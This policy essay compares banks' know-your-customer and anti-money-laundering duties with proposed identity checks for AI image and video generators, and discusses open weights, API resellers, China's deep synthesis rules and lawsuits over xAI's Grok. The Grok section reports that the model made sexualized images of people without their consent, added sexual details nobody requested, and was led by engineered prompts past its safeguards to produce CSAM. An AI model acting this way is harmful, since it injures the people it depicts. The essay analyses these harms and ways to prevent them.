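# Know-your-customer duties for image and video generators, and what open weights take out of reach

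## What banks must do, and how image models reach their users

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is before serving them and to keep that information current. They are part of anti-money-laundering (AML) law, which also requires banks and similar firms to monitor transactions, keep records and report suspicions to a government unit. Some writers and companies want the firms that run AI image and video generators to take on comparable duties, so that someone can find and shut out the people who make sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or fraudulent video. Whether that would work depends on what the bank duties are and on how people get access to the models, some of which anyone can download and run at home.

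### One customer, from account opening to report

When a used-car dealer opens an account at an American bank, the bank must follow the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the regulations that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes under it. Before opening the account, the bank must obtain the dealer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, which is a taxpayer number for an American and can be a passport number for a foreigner. eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, the government's online text of these rules, allows the bank to verify these details within a reasonable time after the account opens. The bank can look at a driver's license or passport, or compare the details with a credit bureau's file or a public database.

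The bank must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer, a standard well below certainty. It must also decide in advance what to do when it cannot form that belief: when to refuse the account, what to allow while the checks run, when to close the account and when to report the customer. It must also compare the customer's name with government lists of known or suspected terrorists.

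If the dealer opens the account for a company, the bank must identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. Under the present rule, these are anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person who runs it.

The bank must then carry out customer due diligence, which means judging how risky each customer is and checking the riskier ones more closely. It has to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship and build a risk profile from it, but for most accounts the regulation lets the bank decide what counts as risky. A dealer who expects to deposit about $40,000 a month, mostly in checks and card receipts, has given the bank a baseline. One who expects to deal mainly in cash would probably face questions about where the money comes from and more frequent account reviews than other customers.

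Banks must also monitor transactions, screening each customer's activity for patterns that suggest crime. In practice, software raises alerts and staff review them. One legal ground for suspicion is that a transaction does not fit "the particular customer", which a bank can judge only if it knows what the customer does for a living. The identity check at the start therefore gives the bank a baseline for monitoring, as well as a way to find the customer later.

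Suppose the dealer's account begins to receive round sums from strangers and sends them abroad the same day. The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN, if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that someone is trying to disguise it, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the bank has 30 days to file from first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect and needs time to identify one. If a scheme is still running and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. If the activity continues after the first report, the bank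 can file again 30 days after the end of each 90-day period, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, a summary of guidance from October 2025. The guidance also confirms that banks need not record why they decided against filing a report.

Neither the bank nor any employee may disclose the SAR, to the dealer or anyone else outside the permitted channels, and a bank that receives a subpoena for one must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. The law shields the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for having reported, so a dealer who turns out to be honest has little prospect of suing over it. Banks worried for years about how much they could tell a customer without revealing the report. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding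 Communications with Customers* (2026), issued in September, allows a bank to ask the dealer where funds came from, discuss the transactions themselves, and explain that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, even though the agencies accept that a sensible person might then infer that a report was filed.

The bank keeps the dealer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, its verification notes for five years after making them, and each SAR with its supporting documents for five years after filing. The bank gives investigators the supporting documents on request, so a short report can lead to much more detailed records.

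Banks take these duties seriously because failing at them can bring fines and, if the violation is willful, criminal charges. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges over its AML program and agreed to pay about $3 billion. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty on a broker-dealer under the Act and its second on that firm, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports. A month earlier, New York's financial regulator fined Swedbank $50 million for withholding information during an investigation, an offense separate from any laundering. Regulators also fine individuals. The New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024) reports that FinCEN fined a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank $450,000, and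 another regulator added $50,000.

### How the duties grew, and where they stand in late 2026

These rules developed piecemeal. The 1970 Act mainly required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress made money laundering itself a crime in 1986. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* introduced the general duty to report suspicions to the Treasury in 1996.

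The first attempt to write customer knowledge into regulation failed. In December 1998 the banking agencies proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer", which would have made banks learn where customers' money came from and watch for departures from their normal pattern. More than 200,000 people and organizations commented, nearly all opposed and many objecting to surveillance, and the agencies withdrew the proposal in March 1999. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The U.S. Treasury and the banking agencies proposed the identification rule for banks in July 2002 and finished it in 2003. Risk profiles and ongoing monitoring became an explicit requirement in 2016, which brought back much of what the public had rejected in 1999. Compliance staff sometimes call that requirement the "fifth pillar", a nickname that appears in FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering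 and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The older four are internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training.

All of these duties remain in force in December 2026, though FinCEN is rewriting several of them. In April it proposed a reform of AML programs that would require a documented risk assessment, push banks to shift effort from ordinary customers to risky ones, and reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures. In August that was still a proposal, with no date for a final version, according to a rule tracker from the accounting and advisory firm BDO (2026). On November 17 FinCEN also proposed changes to the due diligence rule. Banks would no longer have to collect the owners' details again each time an existing company customer opens another account, which FinCEN had already allowed by order in February. They could ask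 about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warranted it, but could no longer identify a company's owner by an individual taxpayer number, which people without a Social Security number use. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm calls the information-gathering changes politically controversial and advises banks to proceed carefully, since a later administration might ask why they collected the data and whether it went to immigration enforcement.

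Efforts to extend the regime to new trades have also had uneven results. Investment advisers were due to be covered in January 2026, but FinCEN postponed their rule to 2028. In March 2026, a federal court in Texas threw out a reporting rule for cash home purchases, and the government has appealed. BDO lists a planned rule for antiquities dealers as withdrawn. Issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency, are being brought in because a 2025 act of Congress directs regulators to treat the issuers as financial institutions. None of these measures covers image generators, and extending the regime to them in the United States would presumably require a separate statute.

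Outside the United States, the common reference is the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. The FATF first published them in 1990 and has revised them often since. They have no direct legal force, but more than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to carrying them out, and the FATF grades each one on how far its law complies. In 2020 it rated the United States "largely compliant" on customer due diligence and noted, among other gaps, that investment advisers were still outside the rules.

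European Union law imposes similar duties. Banks must identify and monitor customers, keep records for five years, and report suspicions confidentially to a national financial intelligence unit. The duty to report applies whatever the amount, while the American rule has a $5,000 threshold. This makes the European rule the closer model for images, which have no amount. Each member state currently applies its own statute under a common EU directive. A directly binding regulation will replace most of these national rules on July 10, 2027, and a new EU authority in Frankfurt is to supervise some of the riskiest cross-border firms directly from 2028.

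### Splitting payments and borrowing accounts

People have had fifty years to find ways around these rules, and two of the ways have close relatives among users of image models.

The first is structuring. An American bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. A dealer with $28,500 in cash might bring in $9,500 on each of three days. Doing so to avoid the report is a federal crime, even if the dealer earned the money honestly. FinCEN and the banking agencies explained in October 2025 that a bank does not have to file a SAR just because a deposit is slightly below $10,000; it must suspect an attempt to evade the report. FinCEN sometimes changes the threshold. In certain zip codes near the southwest border, money services businesses, such as check cashers and remittance shops, must currently report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Morrison Foerster.

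Banks defend against structuring mainly by adding up a customer's transactions. The SAR threshold applies to transactions that together reach $5,000, and a bank can add up three deposits only if it knows that the same person made them. If the dealer had three accounts under three names, each account would look unremarkable.

The second way around the rules is to use somebody else's account. Few banks have branches everywhere, so a bank in one country opens a correspondent account at a bank in another to make and receive payments for its own customers. When a parts supplier in Central Asia gets paid in dollars, the money may well pass through an account that the supplier's bank holds in New York. The New York bank knows the foreign bank but usually not the supplier. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, confirms that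 American rules contain "no general requirement" to investigate a foreign bank's own customers. The New York bank must instead assess the foreign bank's business, how well its home country supervises it, what is known of its anti-money-laundering record, and whether the traffic through the account matches what the foreign bank said it would be.

The foreign bank may let other banks use its New York account, which examiners call nesting. This can be innocent, since it may be the only way for a small bank to reach the dollar system, but it puts another bank between the New York bank and the person paying. Signs of nesting include payments to countries where the foreign bank has no known business, and volumes far above what it normally handles. For some foreign banks, such as those with an offshore license or a license from a country that the Treasury has singled out over laundering, the New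 York bank must find out whether other banks use the account and take reasonable steps to assess the risk, which can include learning who those banks are. The New York bank's procedures must cover refusing the account, suspending transactions, filing a SAR or closing the account when it cannot do its checks.

Congress banned US banks outright from holding correspondent accounts for one kind of intermediary, the foreign shell bank, which has no physical presence in any country. The ban is meant to keep shell banks from "direct or indirect access" to the American financial system, according to guidance from the federal deposit insurer (FDIC, 2024).

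US law is more relaxed when the intermediary has the same duties as the bank and is accountable for them. A bank may rely on another financial institution's identity check of a shared customer if the reliance is reasonable, the other institution is subject to its own AML rule and supervised by a federal regulator, and a contract requires that institution to certify every year that it is running its AML program.

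### Why a payment needs a bank's consent

A gatekeeper is a firm that the law makes responsible for checking the people who use its service. These checks only work if people have to use the service, as they mostly do for large payments. A bank deposit is an entry in the bank's own ledger. To pay someone, the depositor asks the bank to change that entry. If the recipient uses another bank, the two banks settle the difference through accounts they hold with each other, with a third bank or with the central bank. A licensed firm carries out every step, and the money doesn't move if the firm refuses.

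A dealer turned away by one bank can try another, but the next bank will ask for the same four details and faces the same fines. People can transfer cash, or cryptocurrency held in a self-hosted wallet, without anyone's permission. But cash is bulky, and launderers usually want to buy a house or a business with it eventually, which brings the money back to a bank. How much crime the regime catches in practice is disputed, but it does mean that most large sums pass through a firm that can refuse them.

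It also gives that firm a fairly clear view of what it is refusing. A bank sees the payer, the amount, the date and usually some description of the payee, but not what the money is for, so it has to ask.

### Who sees the user, the prompt and the picture

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a written instruction (the prompt), often with an uploaded photograph, into a picture or clip. The network is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and a suitable chip can run it. What a provider can know about its users therefore depends on whose computer runs the generator.

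The simplest case is the consumer app. ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney are hosted services, which means the model runs on computers that the provider controls and the user reaches it through an app or a website. The provider can see the account, the network address, any payment details, the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished image. It can block the prompt or the image, and it can log both. Unlike a bank, it has the potential evidence of a crime on its own servers, since the image itself may be illegal. But it knows less than a bank about who the user is, because an email address is often enough to sign up and nobody has checked the name on the account against an identity document.

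Much of the traffic to hosted models comes instead through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send requests to the model. A greeting-card company, for example, can use one to offer its customers illustrations without building a generator. The provider knows the card company, has its billing details, receives every prompt and produces every image. But the person typing is the card company's customer, and to the provider all of those customers can look like one very busy account. Some APIs have an optional field for a code that stands for the individual end user, which lets the provider notice that a hundred bad requests came from one person without learning who it was. Only the developer can connect the code to a name, and only if it collected one.

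Some resellers sell access to dozens of models through a single account, and an app developer may buy from one of them without ever dealing with the companies that made the models. This is nested access, the use of a service through another customer's account, so that the provider sees only the intermediary. It resembles correspondent banking, but with fewer formal requirements. In a variant, the model's maker licenses the weights to a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines, and the maker may see no prompts at all.

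The intermediary may also be the problem. A nudification service is an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and when the person has not agreed, the result is non-consensual intimate imagery. Its operator can build it on somebody else's API, under a bland description such as photo editing, or on downloaded weights, and visitors would probably not notice the difference. Either way, the site is a hosted service whose operator can see the account, the photograph and the result, which is everything a KYC duty would need. But the operator has no wish to report its own customers. Bank regulators had the same problem with shell banks, and dealt with it by requiring respectable banks to refuse to do business with them.

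Some models reach users as open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the model's learned parameters for anyone to download and run. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion this way in August 2022, in a form that ran on a good home graphics card, and developers in several countries have since published stronger models for both images and video. The website that hosts the file may record downloads, but people can also pass copies to each other, so any such record covers only some of the users. The user then runs the model on their own computer, which is called local inference. The prompt, any photograph the user supplies and the resulting picture all stay on that machine, so no provider sees them.

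Many adapters are available for downloaded models. These are small files that change what a model produces, for example so that it depicts a particular person. The most common kind uses low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. The adapter leaves a matrix *W* unchanged but supplies two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* and *A* are only 16 numbers wide on their short side, the adapter holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Because the adapter is so small, a hobbyist can train one on a home computer from perhaps two dozen photographs of somebody's face and post it on a sharing site. The site's operators can see who uploads an adapter and which accounts download it, but not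 the pictures people make with it.

A user without a good graphics card can rent one in a data center and run the downloaded model there. The company that owns the machine knows the account, the payment and the hours of use, but does not ordinarily look at the prompts. This is the only point on the open-weights route where someone has already argued for KYC in some detail. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies should identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report those who match a high-risk profile. Their proposal targeted the training of the most advanced models and explicitly left out the use of finished ones. A threshold set to catch such training would not catch somebody making pictures on a single rented chip. But Egan and Heim also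 observed that a government cannot recall an exported chip or control its use, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment. The same difference applies to image models, because a developer can cut off users of a hosted service but cannot recall published weights or control their use.

### The duties side by side

Most bank duties have a counterpart for a company that runs a generator, but some match only loosely. Banks set thresholds in sums of money, but the number of images a user makes is a poor measure of harm, since a single picture can be a serious crime and ten thousand can be harmless. Banks also know roughly what a car dealer's account should look like, while a normal month of image-making for a teacher or a novelist is much less clear. Companies would also need somewhere to send their reports. US law already requires online services to report apparent CSAM, once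 they know of it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse, but it has no comparable general duty for sexual deepfakes of adults or for fraudulent video. The right-hand column below therefore describes possible equivalents, only parts of which exist as law.

| What a bank must do | Nearest equivalent for a generator |
|---|---|
| Collect and verify a customer's identity | Verify the account holder before the first image, or before riskier uses such as editing photographs of real people |
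| Identify the people behind a company | Establish who owns and runs a business that buys API access |
| Rate the customer's risk and check risky ones more closely | Ask what a developer's product does, and look harder at those that alter photographs of people |
| Monitor transactions | Screen prompts, uploaded photographs and outputs, and watch for patterns across an account |
| Add up split payments | Link requests that one person spreads over several sessions or accounts |
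| Judge correspondent banks and look out for nested ones | Make developers and resellers identify their own users, and cut off those that refuse |
| File a SAR and keep it secret from the customer, with legal protection for the filer | Report suspected abuse to the police or a clearinghouse, under similar secrecy and protection |
| Keep records for five years | Keep identity details and some record of prompts and outputs for a fixed period |
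| Refuse or close an account | Block the user, and recognize the same person if they sign up again |
| Face fines, and prosecution for willful violations | Face penalties for running a service without adequate checks |

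## The case for giving image and video services a bank's duties

An early version of the idea came from Microsoft, which would have had to carry out the duties itself. Its policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023) proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer duties to AI under the name KY3C, for knowing one's cloud, customers and content.

In Microsoft's proposal, "knowing the cloud" meant that developers of the most powerful models would run them only in licensed data centers. "Knowing the customer" meant that, for sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer would have to identify them, whether that company had developed the model, built an app on it or only rented out the computers. Microsoft conceded that it had not worked out who should collect and keep which data. "Knowing the content" meant labeling videos and recordings made by AI models so that people could recognize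 them.

The company's president, Brad Smith, took the proposal to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he credited bank KYC with helping the authorities tackle money laundering and terrorist financing. He also pointed out that large cloud companies already do something similar for their own security by looking for hostile users, disabling their accounts and assessing new accounts for signs of fraud. He gave no figures for how much crime the bank rules prevent, so the precedent mostly shows that the approach is familiar and that large firms can carry it out.

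In the transcript of *Senate Hearing 118-154*, Senator Marsha Blackburn asks how companies can combat Chinese influence campaigns. Smith replies that under KYC, when someone abuses a company's system, the company "knows who is doing it" and is better placed to stop it.

His written testimony limited customer checks to high-risk or otherwise sensitive uses, and accepted that lawmakers would have to weigh crime prevention against privacy and free expression. Image generators were not his main concern. He dealt with deepfakes under the content heading, where the remedy is a label. A generator would have had to mark its pictures as AI-made, but on a narrow reading of the proposal, nobody would have had to check who asked for them. A label might help a voter who sees a faked speech, but it does much less for a girl whose classmates pass around a nude of her that they already know is fake.

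### Liability along the supply chain

In *Combatting deepfakes*, a report for the campaign group Control AI, Miotti and Wasil (2024) argued that labels don't prevent the harm sexual deepfakes cause. They observed that many websites carrying these deepfakes openly describe them as AI-generated, yet the women in them still suffer. They also cited Harvard research in which a team removed watermarks with little trouble. They concluded that the law should stop people from making the images at all, and "make it extremely difficult to create them".

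Miotti and Wasil base their argument on the supply chain for deepfakes. It starts with developers, the few groups with the money and skill to train a strong image model, such as OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney. Next come the providers that offer models to users, which are often the same companies, and the firms that rent out computing power. The people who might make a deepfake come last. Miotti and Wasil put their number in the billions, since some apps need no skill and take less than 30 seconds. Enforcing a law aimed only at those people means finding each offender after the harm is done, whereas the companies are few, easy to find and have a lot to lose.

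The report also argues that the problem is growing fast, citing increases between 2022 and 2023 of more than 400 percent for sexual deepfakes and 3,000 percent for deepfake fraud. The fraud figure deserves some caution because it comes from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks.

Miotti and Wasil would hold every part of the deepfake supply chain accountable. Making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, and victims could sue. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes, showed that users could not easily undo those steps, and kept illegal material out of the training data. As a precedent, they cite satellite navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

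Providers of models and computing power would be liable if they failed to take reasonable steps to monitor use and prevent deepfakes. The report cites banks' know-your-customer duties in support of this proposal. Comparable steps for AI would include detecting users who try to make deepfakes, requiring each user to register a verified account, and offering models only through an API so that the provider can withdraw access.

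FinCEN tells a bank in advance which four details to collect. Under a negligence standard, a court would instead decide, after someone was harmed, whether the provider had done enough. A service that checked identity documents and reviewed suspicious accounts would have a decent defense, while one that accepted any email address and reviewed nothing probably would not. Companies would have a reason to do more than work through a checklist, but they would also have to guess how much checking was enough.

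Miotti and Wasil use Civitai, a site where people share image models and adapters, to illustrate what happens without such a duty. They say a computing supplier cut Civitai off in 2023 after outside researchers found sexual material involving children. They identify the supplier as Amazon, but the article they cite is about a smaller company, OctoML. In either case, the supplier acted voluntarily, and no law had required it to look for such material.

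The scheme assumes that users have no other way to get the models. Miotti and Wasil write that under the proposed rules, malicious users "would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs". For future models, that more or less follows from the liability rule, since a developer who published weights would struggle to show that users could not remove the safeguards. But Miotti and Wasil also accept that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, and by January 2024 people had been downloading Stable Diffusion for well over a year. They describe DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping tool, as especially attractive to deepfake makers because its developers cannot see what users do or stop them.

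### Four things a verified name might do

Proponents usually present identity checks, monitoring and account closures as one package. It is meant to bring at least four benefits, which depend on different things.

Identity checks may deter people before they do any harm. A student who has just shown an app his passport may hesitate to upload a classmate's photograph, even if the filters would have allowed it. The deterrent depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught. If, to use invented numbers, he puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 with a throwaway email account and 1 in 20 with a verified one, verification raises his expected penalty fiftyfold with no change in the law. Miotti and Wasil offer no measurements of this effect. If it exists, it is presumably largest among impulsive amateurs and smallest among professionals who can borrow someone else's documents.

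Identity checks could help trace who made a picture that is already circulating. In October 2023 more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them, and Miotti and Wasil cite reports that the girls did not know which boys were responsible. An identity check would have helped only at the last step, linking an account to a person. Someone would first have had to trace the picture to the service that made it, and then to an account. This can be harder than tracing a bank transfer, which leaves a record of both accounts, because a picture copied from phone to phone may carry no record of where it was made or by whom.

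In *Proposal for Identity Verification and Accountability in AI-Generated Images and Videos*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Al Mustafa suggests embedding a hidden identifier in every image. If watermarks are as easy to remove as Miotti and Wasil believe, this would mostly catch people who do not bother to remove them. A service could also search its logs for the picture, provided it had kept them and investigators knew which service to ask.

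Identity checks could also make bans last. Someone who loses an account tied to an email address can open another in a minute, but if the account depends on a passport, the provider can recognize the same person coming back. This would help most against repeat offenders. In January 2024, more than 100 deepfake advertisements on Facebook used the likeness of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to promote an investment scam. They may have reached 400,000 people, and Miotti and Wasil report that the same group had run another deepfake scam months earlier. A ban at one service does little if the group can move to another, so generators would need a way to share the names of people they had banned. The closest proposal in Microsoft's paper is for data-center operators, developers and a regulator to exchange information about threats.

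Prosecutors have to show that a particular person made a particular picture, and often that the person meant to. A hosted service could give them logs tied to a verified identity, and a prompt that names the victim would be hard to explain away. Al Mustafa would allow the creator's identity to be released only through a legal process, and only where there was evidence of a crime such as blackmail or fraud. That is narrower than the bank system, in which a bank reports its suspicions without being asked. The evidence also helps prosecutors only where the conduct is illegal. New Jersey had no law against making or sharing deepfakes at the time of the school case, which is partly why Miotti and Wasil want new offenses alongside the checks. Congress has since made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

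### Asking more of riskier users

Most proponents want checks that depend on risk, as they do at a bank, and few would require a passport from someone making a birthday card. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how an AI company might run such checks. It proposes vetting people who want access to dual-use models, meaning models that can be used for both legitimate and dangerous purposes. The paper is about harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, such as help with a biological weapon, rather than deepfakes, but the procedure would transfer fairly easily to image and video services.

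A developer would decide which uses to allow and could ask each applicant for a statement of intended use. It could then check a government ID, terrorist lists and press coverage, and look through the applicant's past queries. For riskier customers, Shah and colleagues point to the enhanced checks that banks make, which for a company can mean a full list of its owners. The developer would then watch for the changes that worry banks, such as a jump in usage, a new owner or a network address in a sanctioned country. They also want penalties for people who try to evade monitoring, and cite the law against splitting up bank transactions as a precedent.

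One of their options suits image services particularly well. Everyone gets the full model, and the service checks for permission only when someone tries to use a risky capability. An image generator could run this check when someone uploads a photograph of a real person. Al Mustafa proposed nearly the same rule, and would ask for identity documents only from people who want realistic pictures of others.

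Together, these writers' ideas give a reasonable picture of what a risk-based scheme would require of three very different users of image generators, though none of the writers discusses particular users.

Someone who generates landscapes would sign up with an email address and might never have to prove their identity. The service would still run its ordinary filters on prompts and pictures, but it would have no reason to store a passport number. If this user later uploaded a photograph of a neighbor, the service would check their identity at that point.

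Someone who edits photographs of strangers would face the check on the first day. The service would compare an identity document with a live picture of the user's face, ask what the editing was for, and record the answer. A man who wants to make nude images of his colleagues could claim to be a wedding photographer, but the service could then compare his behavior with that claim. A wedding photographer uploads large batches showing many different people and asks for better lighting. Repeated attempts to remove one woman's clothes would not fit that pattern, and would lead to a block, a review and perhaps a report. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes reports to law enforcement in its outline of how AI companies might carry out customer due diligence.

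An identity check triggered by faces would also apply to parents who retouch pictures of their children, because software can detect a face but cannot tell whether it belongs to a stranger. The service could exempt self-portraits only by first checking what the user looks like.

A business that sends a million requests a day would go through something close to opening a corporate bank account. The provider would establish who owns the business, what it sells, who its users are and how much traffic to expect. If a greeting-card company sends almost nothing but text prompts and a tenth of its requests suddenly include photographs of women, the provider should call and ask why. Even if only 1 request in 10,000 is abusive, that makes 100 a day from a single customer in good standing.

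The proposals differ on who should identify the people behind those 100 requests. Microsoft would leave this to the card company, which deals with them directly. Miotti and Wasil would also hold the model's provider liable if it failed to monitor. The difference may not matter much for a card company, but it matters a great deal for a nudification service, whose operator has no wish to report its own customers. Miotti and Wasil's rule looks better in that case.

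All of this depends on the provider still controlling the model. Shah and colleagues warn that someone who obtains the weights may be able to bypass many of these measures, so they pair the access checks with precautions against theft. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that protection.

### China's real-identity rule

China has already put much of this into law. Its *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on January 10, 2023, and cover online services that use AI to generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes.

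Article 9 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) contains the identity rule. In China Law Translate's English version, providers must "verify the real identity information of the users" by means such as mobile phone numbers, identity card numbers, organizations' registration codes or a state online identity service, and "must not provide information publication services" to anyone who has not been verified. The Chinese original has the same two parts. The duty to verify covers users in general, including people who only make content, but the explicit ban concerns publishing. It is therefore not entirely clear that a service must refuse to make a picture for an unverified user who intends to keep it private.

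In China, a phone number can serve as identification because carriers register numbers against identity documents. The same check would prove much less in a country where shops sell anonymous SIM cards. The Chinese Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since July 2025, also lets people obtain a code from a state identity service. The code, made of letters and digits, corresponds to a real identity without displaying it. A provider could then know that a user is identifiable without learning the user's name, which the state would hold.

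Article 10 contains most of the remaining bank duties. Providers must review users' inputs and the outputs, by software or by hand, and keep logs. When they find illegal content, they must report it to the internet regulator and other authorities and take action against the user, ranging from a warning to closing the account. Other articles require them to mark generated content and, if they offer face or voice editing, to prompt users to notify the person depicted and obtain that person's consent. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added labeling rules that cite these provisions as part of their legal basis.

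The Chinese rule is broader than the proposals above. It has no exemption for low-risk users, so even people making landscapes must verify their identity. Providers must also look for far more than fraud and sexual abuse, because the provisions cover "negative" information and forbid using these services to harm the image of the nation. Logs used to identify the maker of a fake nude can also be used to identify a satirist, which is one reason people elsewhere object to identity checks.

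Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rule has reduced abuse, because the provisions do not require anyone to publish how many users providers turned away, accounts they closed or reports they sent. Even with those figures, the effect of the identity checks would be hard to isolate, because the checks began alongside content review, marking and a duty on app stores to vet the apps they carry. The identity rule also applies only to services, so it does not cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home for private use.

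## The case against identity checks on people who make images

Outside China, people who oppose identity checks for image generators disagree about what is wrong with the checks. Some say that a company able to see a harmful request should refuse it, whoever is asking. Others object to making people give their names before they speak. Opponents also worry that honest users' passport scans may leak and that some honest users have no passport.

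### Refusing to make the picture

A company that runs an image generator can see what the customer wants, whereas a bank has to ask what a payment is for. If a boy requests a fake nude of a girl in his class, the company can refuse. Nobody then has to trace him, and she doesn't have to get a picture taken down, because none was made.

In January 2026, after xAI limited image-making on its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers, Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher in Britain, called the logic of identifying users "reactive". He said it might help to find offenders once the images exist but puts no meaningful limits on the model (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs Grok users had turned into explicit images, told Nolan that the change left victims to report the abuse and the police to track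 people down.

An identity rule also requires providers to collect personal details from every user it covers, most of whom would never ask for anything abusive. Refusing abusive requests affects those users only when the filter blocks a legitimate request by mistake.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, sued xAI in London on June 3, 2026, for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She is asking the court to order limits on what Grok produces. Asato spent 18 months campaigning for a ban on nudification apps. After she criticized Grok in public, its users made sexualized pictures of her and a video showing men chloroforming her before an implied assault. She says that X, the social network that carries Grok, repeatedly rejected complaints and removed the material only after a lawyer got in touch, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn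 Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

Her lawyers blame the design of the system. They allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details that users had not requested, and that its standing instructions told it to "assume good intent". *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that she also wanted an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to keep Grok from making manipulated images of her. The order would make xAI delete every copy of the existing images and stop training on her data, and neither these measures nor the allegations depend on knowing who typed the prompts.

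The company, now called SpaceXSI, denied liability in a defense dated October 29. It says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy because reasonable people would recognize the other images as AI-generated and implausible. It also says that it did not determine what users typed and that she is not entitled to the order. Asato responds, in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), that a company that built the model, rewrote users' requests and published the results from its own account cannot call itself a bystander. As of late November, the court had not decided the claim.

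Virginia and Oregon also sued SpaceX over its product the same month. The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of letting users make sexual deepfakes and of falsely marketing Grok and X as generally safe.

Proponents of identity checks can answer that filters fail, and that when they do, it helps to know who the user is. Reuters found in early February, weeks after xAI had tightened its limits, that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In July xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make CSAM. The company says he engineered his prompts to defeat the safeguards, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

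They can also point out that a company that runs a generator often knows no more than a bank does about what customers will use its product for. The same clip of a finance minister recommending an investment fund could be satire or part of a fraud. A nude of an adult may be lawful if that person agreed to it. A company that refused all such requests would turn away satirists and consenting models. Even Asato's request raises a related difficulty, because Grok could not reliably avoid depicting her without a way to recognize her face. If many people wanted the same protection, the company would need a file of their faces.

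The argument for refusing requests rather than checking identities seems close to decisive for CSAM, since no customer's identity could make the image acceptable and knowing who the customer is helps only after a filter has failed. The argument is much weaker for fraudulent video. Miotti and Wasil want developers to build in limits and providers to register users, so much of the disagreement is about whether filtering is enough.

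### Why the bank rules survived in court

The privacy objection has already failed once in the United States, in a case about bank records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that a bank keeping records on the Treasury's orders was acting as the government's agent and seizing its customers' records, in violation of the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the bank was itself a party to the transactions, many banks had kept such records anyway, and investigators could obtain them only through existing legal process.

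The Court also upheld the requirement to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000, but it ruled only on the banks' objections. The depositors had no standing to challenge the requirement because none of them claimed to have made a transaction that large. The Court did not consider suspicious activity reports (SARs), which came two decades later.

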